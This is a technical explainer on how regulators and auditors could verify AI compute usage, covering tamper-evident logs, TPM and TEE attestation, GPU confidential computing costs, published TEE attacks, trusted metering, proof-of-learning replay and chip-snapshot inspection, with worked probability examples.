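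Some of these methods are widely used. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) notes in *NovaFabric* that Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for websites' security certificates, uses append-only Merkle trees at internet scale. Amazon's CloudTrail, which logs requests to its cloud services, issues signed files of hashes so that customers can check whether anyone has altered their logs. Amazon holds the signing key, so these files help a customer detect tampering by an intruder more than they help a regulator detect tampering by Amazon.

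### Protecting the newest records

A usage record can wait an hour for the next commitment if nobody is likely to attack the machine in the meantime. But an intruder who has just gained root is most interested in the records from the last few seconds, which contain the evidence of the break-in. Those records may still be in a memory buffer, where the intruder can alter or delete them before they reach safe storage.

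Saving every record somewhere safe before allowing the event to proceed is too slow to be practical. Ahmad and colleagues found that sending one 512-byte block through a USB 3.0 connection took about 90 microseconds, so a machine that produced 100,000 such records a second would need nine seconds to save one second's records. Sending them 2,000 at a time would cut this to about 0.22 seconds, but the records would have to wait in memory until 2,000 had accumulated.

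Three research systems handle this in different ways.

| System | Main test set-up | Measured cost | How long records are exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custos | Four-core Intel server for speed; 100 virtual machines for audits | 1.3 to 6.4 percent slower than with ordinary Linux auditing | Until another machine audits them, usually within 10 seconds and at most 28 |
| HardLog | Linux computer with a small separate computer attached by USB | 6.3 percent slower on average than with no auditing | Up to 15 milliseconds, but not at all when a program starts |
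| Nitro | Virtual machines with 36 logical processor cores each | Less than a quarter of the overhead of an earlier system, QuickLog2, on average in ordinary applications | Root can delete them until another machine collects the log, but the auditor can detect this |

The percentages for Custos and HardLog are not comparable, because Custos's figure leaves out the overhead of the Linux audit subsystem that was already running.

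Custos uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates code and data even from root. For each record, the TEE updates a running hash, which takes 0.92 microseconds. It produces a signature, which takes far longer, only when another machine asks to audit the log. An earlier TEE design needed about 800 microseconds per record. In one test, each of 100 rented machines audited four others, chosen at random, every 10 seconds and kept copies of their logs. Paccagnella and colleagues then replayed a recorded attack in which the intruder gained root and immediately erased the log. The last two seconds of records were lost, but another machine detected the erasure three seconds later and already had copies of the earlier records. Each machine produced only 32 records a second, and the researchers had to simulate the TEE.

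An intruder who controls several machines could hope that only those machines will audit the one with the evidence. If 50 of the other 100 machines are compromised and each log must be copied to four of them, the chance that all four are compromised is:

(50 ÷ 100) × (49 ÷ 99) × (48 ÷ 98) × (47 ÷ 97) ≈ 5.9 percent

This calculation does not apply to a dishonest provider that owns all the machines and receives the alerts. In that case, an outside auditor would have to take part in the checking.

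HardLog handles events according to how dangerous they are. Starting a program or changing a user's permissions often comes just before an attacker takes control, so the kernel waits until the separate device has saved all the records so far. This suits compute tracing, because program starts are the records an auditor most needs. The kernel sends records of more frequent events, such as reading a file, within 15 milliseconds. The device accepts new records but blocks changes to old ones, and only an authenticated administrator can delete them. A crash doesn't cause a false alarm, because the device protects the records themselves and doesn't infer tampering from a failed proof.

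Ahmad and colleagues considered 15 milliseconds safe because the fastest log-deletion attack they knew of took a few hundred. An attack that took less than 15 milliseconds could still succeed. HardLog also assumes that the machine is trustworthy at first and that nobody attacks the device physically, so it does not protect the log from a provider that can unplug the device. The released HardLog code is a prototype, and its repository has been read-only since August 2025.

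*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a system that needs no special hardware. Nitro uses eBPF probes to calculate a MAC for each record inside the kernel as soon as the event occurs, then replaces the key, as in Schneier and Kelsey's method. Each processor core has its own keys, so the cores don't have to wait for one another. The records then stay in memory for up to about a second before a program writes them to disk. An intruder can delete them during that time, but can't recover the old keys needed to hide the deletion.

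To save space, Nitro combines all the MACs from a core into one running value, called a tag, and stores a copy of it only occasionally. If the copies were unencrypted, an intruder could cut the log off at the point where one was made and present that copy as the current tag, hiding the removal of later records. Nitro therefore encrypts the copies. The auditor can also use them to find how much of an altered log is still genuine.

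Adding cryptography to an existing recorder can make it lose records. When Zhao and colleagues added their method to eAudit without redesigning it, overhead rose nearly sixfold and data loss about 35-fold. In seven stress tests, QuickLog2 lost between 31 and 98 percent of its data, while Nitro lost at most 2.2 percent. Zhao and colleagues suggest combining a system like theirs with storage like HardLog's, because signing reveals alterations but does not preserve the original records. That combination seems better than either system alone for an operator who can install extra hardware.

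### When a record is saved

If the provider tells an auditor that a record exists before the kernel has copied it from memory to disk, a power failure can erase the record. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, argues that no cryptography can prevent this. A system must either wait until a record is stored before confirming it, or accept that a confirmed record may disappear.

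Beshane's prototype records whether an AI request complied with a policy, and returns a signed receipt showing the record's sequence number and whether the record is durable, meaning it should survive a crash. In buffered mode, the system returns the receipt immediately and marks the record as not durable. In its two synchronised modes, it first instructs the operating system to force the data to storage, and marks the record as durable only if the operating system reports success. Durability still depends on the operating system and the disk working as documented, and there is only one copy of the record.

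On an Apple M4 Pro computer with four requests running at a time, buffered mode handled about 27,000 requests a second, with a median delay of 0.14 milliseconds. The synchronised modes handled about 242 a second, with a median delay of 16 milliseconds. Running more requests at once did not help, because the system saves records one at a time to keep them in order.

At that rate, a system could save about 21 million records a day. A job scheduler could therefore wait for a durable record before starting each job, but a kernel could not do the same for each system call. If saving fails, Beshane's system stops instead of continuing with a gap in the sequence. After a crash, it discards an unfinished last record, which should reduce false alarms, but it rejects a log with a missing or damaged record anywhere else.

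A customer who keeps the receipt can later demand the matching record and an inclusion proof. This helps in a billing dispute, but not if the customer and the provider agree to hide a job, because the customer will not produce the receipt. The provider could also restore an older copy of the entire log, which would pass every local check. Beshane acknowledges that detecting such a rollback, or two conflicting logs, requires an outside witness.

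### False and missing records

Kelsey warned, in the post that Travis H. quoted, that cryptographic logs work only if the machine writes accurate entries in the first place. If Fenwick's simulation used 32 hours of processor time but the provider records 25 hours before calculating the hash, the false figure gets a valid place in the tree, a valid signature and a durable receipt. Witnesses will help to preserve the false figure, because they will detect any attempt to correct it secretly.

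NovaFabric, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's prototype for recording what AI agents do, rejected all three kinds of tampering in its tests, but its logs were incomplete. Although it captured every expected call to an AI model or tool, its records scored an average of only 0.652 out of 1 when compared with all the evidence each test should have produced.

Sequence numbers do not reveal a job that the provider ran without recording, because the next recorded job gets the next number and the log has no gap.

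## Proving which software made the record

A provider can falsify all its usage records at once by editing one line of its kernel. If the edited kernel adds only three-quarters of each interval to a process's total, every record will already be too low when the kernel hashes and signs it. Another small edit could leave out any program whose name is on a list.

A modified kernel can return the original's name and version, so asking a machine which kernel it is running doesn't help. In *RFC 9683*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document on checking network equipment, Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay call this the "Lying Endpoint" problem. The usual solution is attestation, a signed statement of which software a machine is running. The statement is rooted in hardware and relies on a component that the kernel can't control.

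### Measured boot

That component is often a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with its own private keys and 24 registers. The registers used for start-up begin at zero each time the machine powers on. The machine then starts in stages:

1. A small piece of trusted code hashes the rest of the firmware, the software built into the machine, and then runs it.
2. The firmware hashes the boot loader, the program that loads the kernel, and then starts it.
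3. The boot loader hashes the kernel and then starts it.

At each stage, the code that is already running writes the new hash to a log and sends it to the TPM. The TPM uses it to extend a register, which Intel's *TPM Event Logs* describes as joining the hash to the register's old value and hashing the result:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

Here m is the measurement, the hash of the next piece of software. This is the hash chain from the previous section, kept inside a chip. With the same toy hash function, measurements of 12 for the firmware, 7 for the boot loader and 30 for the kernel take the register from 0 to 12, then to 30, then to 39. If the provider has modified the kernel so that its measurement is 31, the register ends at 40.

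The modified kernel can't undo this, because the boot loader sent the kernel's measurement to the TPM before the kernel started. Software can extend these registers but can't set them to a chosen value. With the toy function, the kernel could get back to 39 by extending the register once more with 27, but finding such a number isn't feasible with SHA-256.

To check the machine, the auditor sends it a nonce, a random number that the auditor uses only once. The TPM signs the register values together with the nonce, using a key that never leaves the chip. Engineers call the result a quote. The machine returns the quote with its log, and Fedorkow and colleagues advise against trusting the machine in any of these cases:

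- The signature is invalid.
- The nonce is not the one the auditor sent, so the quote may be an old one.
- Hashing the log entries in order does not produce the signed register values.
- An important log entry does not match an approved value.
- The quote is too old when it arrives.

The log needs no protection of its own, since any change would make it disagree with the registers. The Linux kernel documentation's *TPM Event Log* explains that the log is useful because register values are hard to interpret alone. In the example, a register value of 40 instead of 39 shows that something changed, but the log is needed to tell that it was the kernel.

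Real machines spread the measurements over several registers. In the layout that Fedorkow and colleagues suggest, register 0 covers the firmware and register 4 covers the boot loader. Most even-numbered registers cover code and most odd-numbered ones cover settings, so an administrator can change a setting without changing the value for the code. The approved values usually come from the software's manufacturer. An auditor tracing compute would need a list of kernels whose recording functions someone had examined, and of the start-up settings that turn recording on.

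Measured boot does not stop a modified kernel from running. It also depends on the first piece of code, which no earlier code can measure. A machine running modified software could forward the auditor's nonce to an unmodified machine and return that machine's quote. To prevent this, Fedorkow and colleagues use two keys in each TPM, one to identify the machine the auditor is connected to and one to sign quotes, and both keys' certificates give the same serial number. But they warn that an auditor may be unable to detect a counterfeit device containing a stolen TPM. A provider could build such a device with a TPM from one of its own machines.

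A provider could pass every daytime check by running the approved kernel during the day and restarting the machine with a modified one at night. The auditor could make this harder by demanding a quote with each hourly commitment to the log. Current TPMs also count their own resets and include the count in each quote, which would reveal the restarts.

### Files loaded after the kernel starts

The kernel's hash does not cover the programs that run on top of it. The audit daemon, `auditd`, and the file with the administrator's rules load later, so a provider could pair an approved kernel with a doctored daemon. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) adds such files to the chain of measurements. *IMA and EVM Concepts*, part of the IMA documentation, explains that when a process opens or runs a file that the administrator's policy covers, the kernel hashes it, adds the hash to a log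 and extends a TPM register, usually number 10. The first entry in the log is a hash of registers 0 to 9, which connects the log to the start-up that preceded it.

According to the IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log*, the auditor replays this log until the calculated value matches the quote. But the register has no single approved value, because programs open files in a different order each time. With the toy function, measurements of 5 then 8 give 58, but 8 then 5 give 85. The auditor therefore has to check the individual log entries, and there may be thousands.

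IMA normally measures the same contents only once, so an entry for a mining program would not show how many nights it ran. Another IMA feature is more useful for tracing because it adds the file's hash to the ordinary audit log, together with the process number, login ID and session. The entry for Fenwick's simulation would then contain the program's hash next to `auid=1004` and `ses=57`. The administrator has to write a rule to turn this on, since none of Linux's built-in policies includes one. If the rule covers only programs that a process executes, the command `python train.py` adds the hash of Python. A rule that covers files a process reads would also add the hashes of `train.py` and a great many other files.

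IMA hashes a file when a process first accesses it, so it does not detect an attacker who changes the program in memory afterwards. Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous checking of running software to other researchers. IMA can also cause false alarms after a kexec, a quick Linux restart that switches to a new kernel without resetting the hardware. The TPM keeps its old register values, so the auditor needs the logs from before and after the restart. Even then, measurements made between loading the new kernel and switching to it are lost from the log, so the log may not match register 10 although nobody has tampered with it.

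### Who supplies the evidence and who judges it

A quote is convincing only to someone who trusts the chip's manufacturer and has a sound list of approved values. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the IETF's general architecture for attestation, published as an informational document. It sets out the roles in any attestation system, which apply to compute tracing roughly as follows.

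| Role | What the role involves | Who might fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Producing evidence about its own software | The provider's machine |
| Endorser | Vouching that the hardware produces sound evidence | The chip's manufacturer |
| Reference Value Provider | Supplying the approved values | The kernel's developer, or a body that examined the kernel |
| Verifier | Comparing the evidence with those values | The auditor |
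| Relying Party | Acting on the result | A regulator |

One organisation may fill several of these roles. This is harmless when a company checks its own routers, but dangerous when the provider is under suspicion. If the provider supplies the reference values, it can put a modified kernel on the approved list. If it runs the Verifier, it can approve any evidence it likes. A provider that develops its own kernel would naturally supply the reference values for it, so someone independent would have to examine the code first.

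Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish two ways of delivering the result. In the passport model, the machine gets a result from the Verifier and shows it to any Relying Party. In the background-check model, the machine gives its evidence to the Relying Party, which forwards it to the Verifier. The passport model discloses less about the provider's systems to a regulator, while the background-check model lets the regulator choose when to start a check. Both models require the Verifier to trust the manufacturer's signature, which an inspector from a state that distrusts the manufacturer's home country may not want to do.

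### Confidential virtual machines and GPUs

Even with measured boot, a provider can interfere with a virtual machine through the hypervisor, for example by copying a logging key from memory, as in the previous section. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is designed to prevent this. In TEEs such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine with keys that the hypervisor never has. Intel's older SGX isolates only a single process or part of one. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) considers TDX more relevant than SGX because it could isolate an entire virtual machine used for training.

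According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026), a TEE's attestation report contains a hash of the TEE's initial code and configuration, the auditor's nonce, and a signature with a certificate chain leading back to the processor's manufacturer. The auditor checks the signature, compares the hash with an approved one and confirms that the nonce is fresh.

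These fields do not include the customer's name, the amount of compute used, or the programs that the virtual machine loaded later. Software inside the TEE can sign additional facts. For an agency that uses an AI model to help score grant applications, Bicakci proposes that the software sign a record linking hashes of the application to the model, the scoring rules, the time and the result. A meter inside a TEE could sign usage records in the same way.

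NVIDIA builds TEEs into its recent AI chips. According to Ansari, the H100 has keys fused into it at the factory, checks its firmware's signature at start-up, and produces attestation reports that a TEE on the CPU verifies. Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested the newer B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. The B200 encrypts the connection to the CPU and the traffic between GPUs, and releases its session keys only after attestation passes.

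In April 2026, Ansari still said the main limitation of GPU TEEs was the lack of support for several GPUs at once. Asad and Grunseid's paper, dated that June, covers running and training models on eight B200s in one machine. Frontier training uses far more chips, spread over many machines, and they did not test transfers between machines. The confidential mode blocks the direct path between network cards and GPU memory, so data sent between machines has to pass through both machines' CPUs. A new standard, TDISP, should eventually remove this detour, but the necessary support was not yet available on their system.

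### What the protection costs

In published measurements, using a GPU TEE reduces the chip's output by anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) both report measurements on H100s.

| Test | Hardware | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
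| Chrapek and Copik | H100 | Running language models | Output 4 to 8 percent lower |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Running two language models at fixed request rates | Output 15.0 and 17.5 percent lower |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Running a language model with unmodified software | About 35 to 39 percent |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s | Running a large model with tuned software | About 1.5 percent on four, 3 percent on eight |
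| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training in 16-bit arithmetic | About 10 to 13 percent |

Wang and colleagues report output losses of 17.7 and 21.1 percent, but they divided each loss by the lower, confidential output. One model produced 1,459 tokens (pieces of text) a second normally and 1,239 in confidential mode, a loss of 15 percent of the normal output. Their machine had Secure Boot, which rejects unsigned start-up software, turned off, so they make no claim about how secure the configuration was. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company called Confidential.ai, did not test security either.

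The extra time in confidential mode goes mainly into communication rather than arithmetic. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one command to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 normally. A test program that sent about 181 commands per step ran 2.4 times slower. When they bundled each step into one command, it ran 4 percent slower. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports a similar pattern on the H200, where the slowdown shrinks as batches and inputs get larger because the chip spends more of its time calculating.

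The slowdown affects metering as well as price. In one of the training tests, confidential mode cut the rate of arithmetic from 627 to 550 trillion operations a second, so a customer using it would need about 14 percent more chip-hours for the same number of operations. A quota in chip-hours would allow that customer fewer operations than others. A provider that estimated operations from chip-hours, using the same utilisation figure for everyone, would overstate the customer's total.

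### A protected meter and a hidden workload

A trusted execution environment (TEE) blocks outside access regardless of the reason for it. Running the auditor's meter inside one makes it hard for the provider to alter the meter, but Fenwick could also run its simulation inside one, and the provider couldn't see what Fenwick was running. Bicakci notes that a TEE hides data from the operating system, the hypervisor and the cloud operator.

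The provider would have only its rental records and outside measurements, as with customers who encrypt their memory on bare metal. Even inside the virtual machine, less information about the GPU is available, because NVIDIA disables detailed profiling and precise timing in confidential mode. Such measurements could leak the secrets that the mode protects.

One possible compromise is to put a logger inside the customer's virtual machine. The provider would run only confidential machines whose attestation reports matched an approved system containing the logger, and the logger would encrypt its records so that only the auditor could read them. The auditor would then receive program starts and usage totals without the provider learning anything about the work. However, the customer normally has root privilege inside the virtual machine and could stop the logger soon after the machine passed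 the check, so the approved system would have to withhold some of that privilege. Customers would object for the same reason as those who rent bare metal to choose their own kernel, and a law requiring such a system would raise constitutional questions about access to encrypted data.

Putting the meter in its own TEE would protect it from both the customer and the provider. But the meter would then be outside the customer's TEE and could count only what crossed the boundary. Alternatively, the customer could reveal only the program's hash. This would work for a published weather model that the auditor can hash independently. If Fenwick wrote its own model, the hash would mean nothing until someone both sides trusted had read the code.

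Ansari judges that attesting workloads on AI chips still needs research before regulators could depend on it. For now, it seems sensible to record every customer's account, capacity and running time from outside the trusted execution environment, and to ask for a logger inside it only when a customer uses enough compute to justify the intrusion.

### Attacks on TEEs

Attacks that academic researchers published in 2025 show that a TEE does not always keep out people with physical access to the machine. Asad and Grunseid are therefore too optimistic when they include such people among those a TEE keeps out. Teams from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham disclosed Battering RAM, and a group that included Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail. In January 2026, the German research centre CISPA published StackWarp, an attack that needs no physical access.

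| Attack | What the researchers compromised | What they needed | How the vendors replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Protected memory on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP machines | Physical access and about $50 of parts | Intel and AMD said that physical attacks of this kind were outside what their products protect against |
| TEE.fail | Secret keys on newer Intel and AMD machines, in some cases including attestation keys | Physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment | Intel and AMD gave the same reply |
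| StackWarp | Confidential virtual machines on AMD processors | Control of the host's software | AMD issued updates and rated the severity as low |

A stolen attestation key is especially harmful to an auditor because whoever has it can sign a report about software running outside a TEE, and the report will pass the usual checks. TEE.fail showed that a stolen key also undermines NVIDIA's GPU protection, which depends on the CPU's attestation.

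The vendors' position on physical attacks is reasonable for a hospital that rents machines from a reputable cloud company and worries mostly about remote intruders. It is much less reassuring for an auditor, because the provider under audit owns the building and can open the machines at any time. A provider with a thousand H100s could also easily afford equipment costing $1,000. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession makes several attacks possible, so a Verifier may choose to trust only devices in a secure place.

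Software flaws can be repaired, and an auditor can refuse machines without the latest updates. But Ansari's account of SGX lists repeated failures, including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe, so an auditor should expect more of them. Each new flaw also casts doubt on reports that the affected machines signed before the flaw was fixed.

Ansari argues that hardware for regulating AI should be designed to reveal tampering, like the arrangements nuclear inspectors use, rather than to be impossible to break. This seems the right standard, because seals, cameras and surprise visits could make it risky for a provider to open its machines. The auditor would then rely on inspectors as well as cryptography.

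### What a valid attestation leaves open

Even if nobody has broken the hardware, a matching hash shows only that the machine started a particular version of the software, which may still have faults. An approved kernel that measured processor time by sampling could miss nearly all the work of a program like the display server in Etsion and colleagues' tests, and attestation would confirm only which kernel had produced the wrong figure.

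Attestation also doesn't reveal machines the auditor doesn't know about. If a provider registers 1,000 machines and keeps another 50 in a different building, all 1,000 can answer every nonce correctly while the unregistered 50 train a forbidden model. The auditor would need other evidence to find them, such as purchase records or electricity bills.

The keys in a TPM or a processor identify the hardware, not the person using it. If a thief logs in with Kimber's key, attestation will confirm only that an approved kernel recorded her login ID.

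## How an outsider can check a usage claim

A usage record can be wrong even if it comes from an approved kernel and has a valid signature. Suppose a provider reports that a customer used 720,000 chip-hours last month to train a translation model. An auditor who doubts this could install a meter that neither party can alter, rerun some of the work, search the chips for traces of other work, or check whether everything the provider declared adds up to the whole data centre.

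| Method | What the auditor needs | What the auditor has to trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected meter | Signed readings from a TEE, or from a monitor below the provider's hypervisor | The processor's manufacturer and the meter's code | Researchers have built and tested prototypes, mainly for CPUs |
| Replay | The program, its starting state and a log of its inputs | A separate machine on which to repeat the work | Researchers have tested it on CPUs, but methods for AI training are still unreliable |
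| Snapshots of a model | Hashes that chips save during training, and the developer's account of the training | The chips' firmware and a complete list of chips | Proposal |
| Compute accounting | A list of declared workloads, and measurements of the whole site | The sensors, and an estimate of how efficiently the chips can work | Proposal |

### A meter that neither party can alter

In 2011, Vyas Sekar (not the Sekar who built eAudit) and Petros Maniatis argued that cloud customers should be able to verify both that their program consumed the resources on the bill and that an agreed policy justified that consumption. A bill can meet the first condition without meeting the second. For example, most of Liu and Ding's methods for overcharging made the processor do real but unnecessary work.

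ALIBI, a prototype that Sekar, Maniatis and three colleagues described in 2013, deals with the first condition for virtual machines. It puts a small trusted monitor underneath the provider's hypervisor. The monitor measures how much memory and processor time each virtual machine receives and reports this to the customer, who can compare it with the bill.

Alder, Asokan and colleagues (2018) built *S-FaaS* to meter much smaller jobs. In the type of cloud service they studied, a customer uploads a short program called a function, and the provider runs it on request and charges for fractions of a second. They assumed that the provider might try to overcharge and that the customer might write a function to lower the meter's reading. Their system therefore puts both the function and the meter in an enclave, a TEE created by Intel's SGX. Inside the enclave, an interpreter runs the function and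 isolates it from the meter.

The meter can't rely on the computer's ordinary clock, because the operating system or hypervisor can change what the enclave reads. It counts time as follows:

1. The enclave runs two threads at once on the same processor core, one for the function and one for a timer.
2. The timer repeats a loop of known length and counts one tick each time it finishes.
3. If the operating system interrupts the function, the processor saves the function's state in a part of memory that the timer is watching. The timer discards the unfinished tick and waits for the function to resume.
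4. When the function ends, the enclave signs the number of ticks, the length of a tick, and the totals for memory and network use.

The customer checks the signature with a public key after attestation has confirmed the key's origin. The function also tags the record, for example with a hash of the caller's credential, so that the provider can't inflate the bill by making its own calls to the function.

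In tests with five programs, metering added an average of 5.3 percent to the running time, or 6.3 percent with encrypted data and a signed receipt. These figures exclude the slowdown from the enclave itself, because Alder and colleagues compared their system with the same interpreter in an unmetered enclave. Dang, Le Tien and Chang (2018), in *Fair Marketplace for Secure Outsourced Computations*, included that slowdown in their tests of a similar meter for people who rent out their own machines. They reported an overhead of as little as 3 percent for programs that mostly calculate and 1.5× for programs that mostly read and write data.

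Alder and colleagues designed their timer so that its errors lower the reading. A provider that charges for time has no reason to interrupt the timer, because it would lose ticks and earn less. Under a legal limit on compute, however, the provider might want a low reading. It could repeatedly interrupt the timer while letting the function run, and the enclave would sign a total that was far too low. A meter for enforcing a limit would have to stop the function whenever the timer stopped.

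AccTEE, a system from 2019, avoids this weakness by counting instructions instead of time. It adds counting code to a program before running it in an enclave. Interrupting the program delays the count but doesn't reduce it, because the program cannot advance without increasing the count. However, a count of CPU instructions is a poor measure of the arithmetic that the program sends to a GPU.

### Checking a bill for AI services

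Many customers pay an AI company for each token its model processes, rather than renting chips. Often the customer's agent decides which calls to make to AI models, and a broker chooses a company to handle each one. Du, Feng and colleagues built TokenProv to check the resulting bills (*Where Did My Tokens Go?*, 2026).

Suppose an agent makes two calls, which cost 3 cents and 5 cents. The broker could bill the customer twice for the 5-cent call and leave out the 3-cent call, charging 10 cents instead of 8. Both entries on the bill would have a genuine signature from the AI company. TokenProv prevents this by requiring both parties to sign whenever a call passes from one to the other. The AI company keeps its copy of the signed record for the 3-cent call and can send it directly to the auditor, who will find no matching entry on the bill. The auditor also compares the calls with spending limits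 that the customer signed at the start, and recalculates the total.

The AI company could still report too many tokens. TokenProv therefore requires the company either to count them in a trusted execution environment (TEE) or to produce a cryptographic proof, which lets an auditor check a calculation without seeing the private data behind it. In tests, producing a proof took about 148 milliseconds per call and checking it took 15. The company can save time by storing a commitment to the data, similar to a hash, and producing the proof only if an auditor asks. For a task with eight calls, this cut the work before the audit from 1.2 seconds to less than 9 milliseconds. When Du and colleagues audited 10 of 100 such tasks, two CPU workers needed 6.27 seconds for the 80 proofs.

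The rest of the system is also fast, adding 54 to 66 milliseconds to each task's running time. With the smallest of the five models tested, a task took about 19 seconds with or without TokenProv.

But the proofs that Du and colleagues timed cover much less than the design requires. They show that the charges follow from the recorded token counts, but not that the company ran the model it named or counted the tokens correctly. Proving that a large model ran correctly would take far more computing than proving that its token count was multiplied by the right price. The TEE test was also limited because it isolated only the signing key, while the accounting ran on the ordinary part of the machine.

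TokenProv rejected all 1,600 attacks in the main security test. It accepted all 500 cases in which the agent and the broker worked together to hide a call, and another 500 in which the AI company joined them. Missing these hidden calls may be acceptable for billing, because the AI company normally wants payment for every call. But an auditor tracing misuse has to expect that everyone who knows about a workload may want to hide it.

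### Running the work again

An auditor who does not trust any meter on the provider's machine can repeat the work on another machine. In 2010, Andreas Haeberlen and colleagues published a method for this, accountable virtual machines, which requires no special hardware. The hypervisor keeps a tamper-evident log of everything from outside that could affect the program, such as network packets, clock readings and the exact moment of each interrupt. The auditor then starts a clean copy of the agreed software, gives it the same inputs at the same points, and compares the messages the copy sends with those in the log. If they differ, the original machine was not running the agreed software correctly.

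The researchers built a prototype and used it to detect several cheats in Counterstrike, an online shooting game. An auditor could use the same replay method to check a usage claim. If the auditor's machine is identical to the provider's, the auditor can also estimate roughly how much processor time the work needs, which was Liu and Ding's standard for a trustworthy meter. But the provider has to hand over the customer's program and data, and a full replay requires as much computing as the original job.

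Golem, a marketplace where people rent out their computers, checks results by sending the same task to several machines and accepting the answer that most of them return, according to Dang and colleagues. With three machines, this takes three times as much computing, and two dishonest owners can still outvote the honest one.

Replay is harder on GPUs because the same program can produce slightly different results each time. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of the steps can change the answer. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds the result to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it first adds 0.4 to 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU does thousands of calculations at once and may combine the results in a different order each time. During AI training, each step starts from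 the result of the previous one, so small differences can grow.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives three more reasons why an auditor cannot repeat an entire training run. Repeating the run would cost as much as the original, the developer would not want to reveal its data and model, and the developer might be able to invent a false history that leads to the same result.

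A method called proof of learning reduces the cost by repeating only parts of the run. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The auditor picks one of these checkpoints, W_i, repeats the next *k* steps with the same data, and compares the result, W′_{i+k}, with the developer's next checkpoint:

‖W_{i+k} − W′_{i+k}‖ < ε

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights. The limit ε has to be large enough to allow for differences in rounding, but small enough to expose a false checkpoint.

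Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the auditor repeats ten, which takes about 1 percent of the computation used in the original training. If the developer invented 100 of the segments, the chance that ten random picks miss all of them is about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰). Repeating 30 segments would cut that chance to about 4 percent.

This calculation assumes that a false segment always fails the test. Shavit notes that later papers found ways to fool the original version of the method. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could hide finished weights in the training data and write code that loads them instead of calculating them. It suggests requiring the code to follow the normal structure of a training program, which would leave fewer places to hide such a trick. When a finished model is run with whole-number arithmetic, the auditor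 might be able to demand an exact match.

### Snapshots saved by the chips

Repeating parts of a declared run can't reveal a run that the developer never declared. Shavit proposes that chips save evidence of what they are training. A large model's weights don't fit on one chip, so each chip holds part of them, and that part changes during training. It typically contains millions or billions of numbers. A different training run is extremely unlikely to produce the same numbers, so an auditor can use them to identify the run.

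1. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies its part of the weights to the provider's storage. It saves a hash of the copy on the chip or sends a signed hash to a server that the auditor trusts.
2. For each run, the provider keeps a training transcript, which consists of the data in order, the settings, and regular checkpoints. It gives the auditor hashes of these.
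3. An inspector chooses chips at random from a list of every chip the provider owns, confirms their serial numbers, looks for physical tampering, and reads the saved hashes.
4. For each hash, the provider has to produce a transcript that leads to those weights. A separate cluster that both sides trust repeats parts of the run and checks whether it obeyed the rules, so the auditor never sees the data or the model.

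The snapshots have to be taken at random moments because a provider that knew the schedule could load false weights just before each one. The physical inspection is meant to catch a provider that has tampered with the chips to defeat their attestation, since Shavit expects most such attacks to leave visible damage.

When Shavit wrote, nobody had a reliable way to carry out the last step. The developer knows the model's true history and may be willing to spend more on faking a different one than it spent on training. To make faking harder, Shavit suggests that the developer submit a hash of its data and settings before training begins, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will save. But this is difficult to apply if the model generates some of its own training data as it learns.

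The firmware would also have to distinguish AI training from other work. AI chips can run weather and climate models too, and Shavit found no straightforward way to tell these apart from training. Until someone finds one, some of the provider's chips would have to be exempt from snapshots, and the auditor could vouch only for the rest. A provider with a customer like Fenwick would have a plausible reason to ask for many exemptions.

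### How many chips to inspect

Suppose 1 percent of a provider's chips took part in an undeclared run, and an inspector examines 300 chips at random. Each choice has a 99 percent chance of missing the run, so the chance that all 300 miss it is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5 percent

This assumes that the log of any chip that took part will show the run, that the provider has far more than 300 chips, and that all of them are on the inspector's list.

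In Shavit's scheme, a chip that took part in a run might not have saved a snapshot. If a chip saves one every ten days on average, it has a 95 percent chance of saving at least one in 30 days (1 − e⁻³). Accounting for the possibility that it saved none raises the inspector's chance of missing the run only slightly, to 5.7 percent. In a week-long run, however, a chip would have about a 50 percent chance of saving a snapshot, and the inspector would miss the run 22 percent of the time.

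The share of chips that took part in the run matters much more than the total number of chips. If the share were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, 300 inspections would miss the run about 74 percent of the time, and inspectors would need about 3,000 to bring the chance of missing it back down to 5 percent. A run of a fixed size uses a smaller share of a larger fleet, so large providers need more inspections. Shavit calculated how many H100s an inspector would have to check each year for a 90 percent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end.

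| Size of the run | Provider has 1,000 chips | Provider has 100,000 chips | Provider has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP (PaLM, a Google model from 2022) | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP (a projected model) | Too few chips to finish in a year | 60 | 6,020 |

Inspecting 24,300 chips a year would heavily burden a single provider, while inspecting 60 would be easy, so the method is much better suited to catching the largest runs than runs the size of GPT-3.

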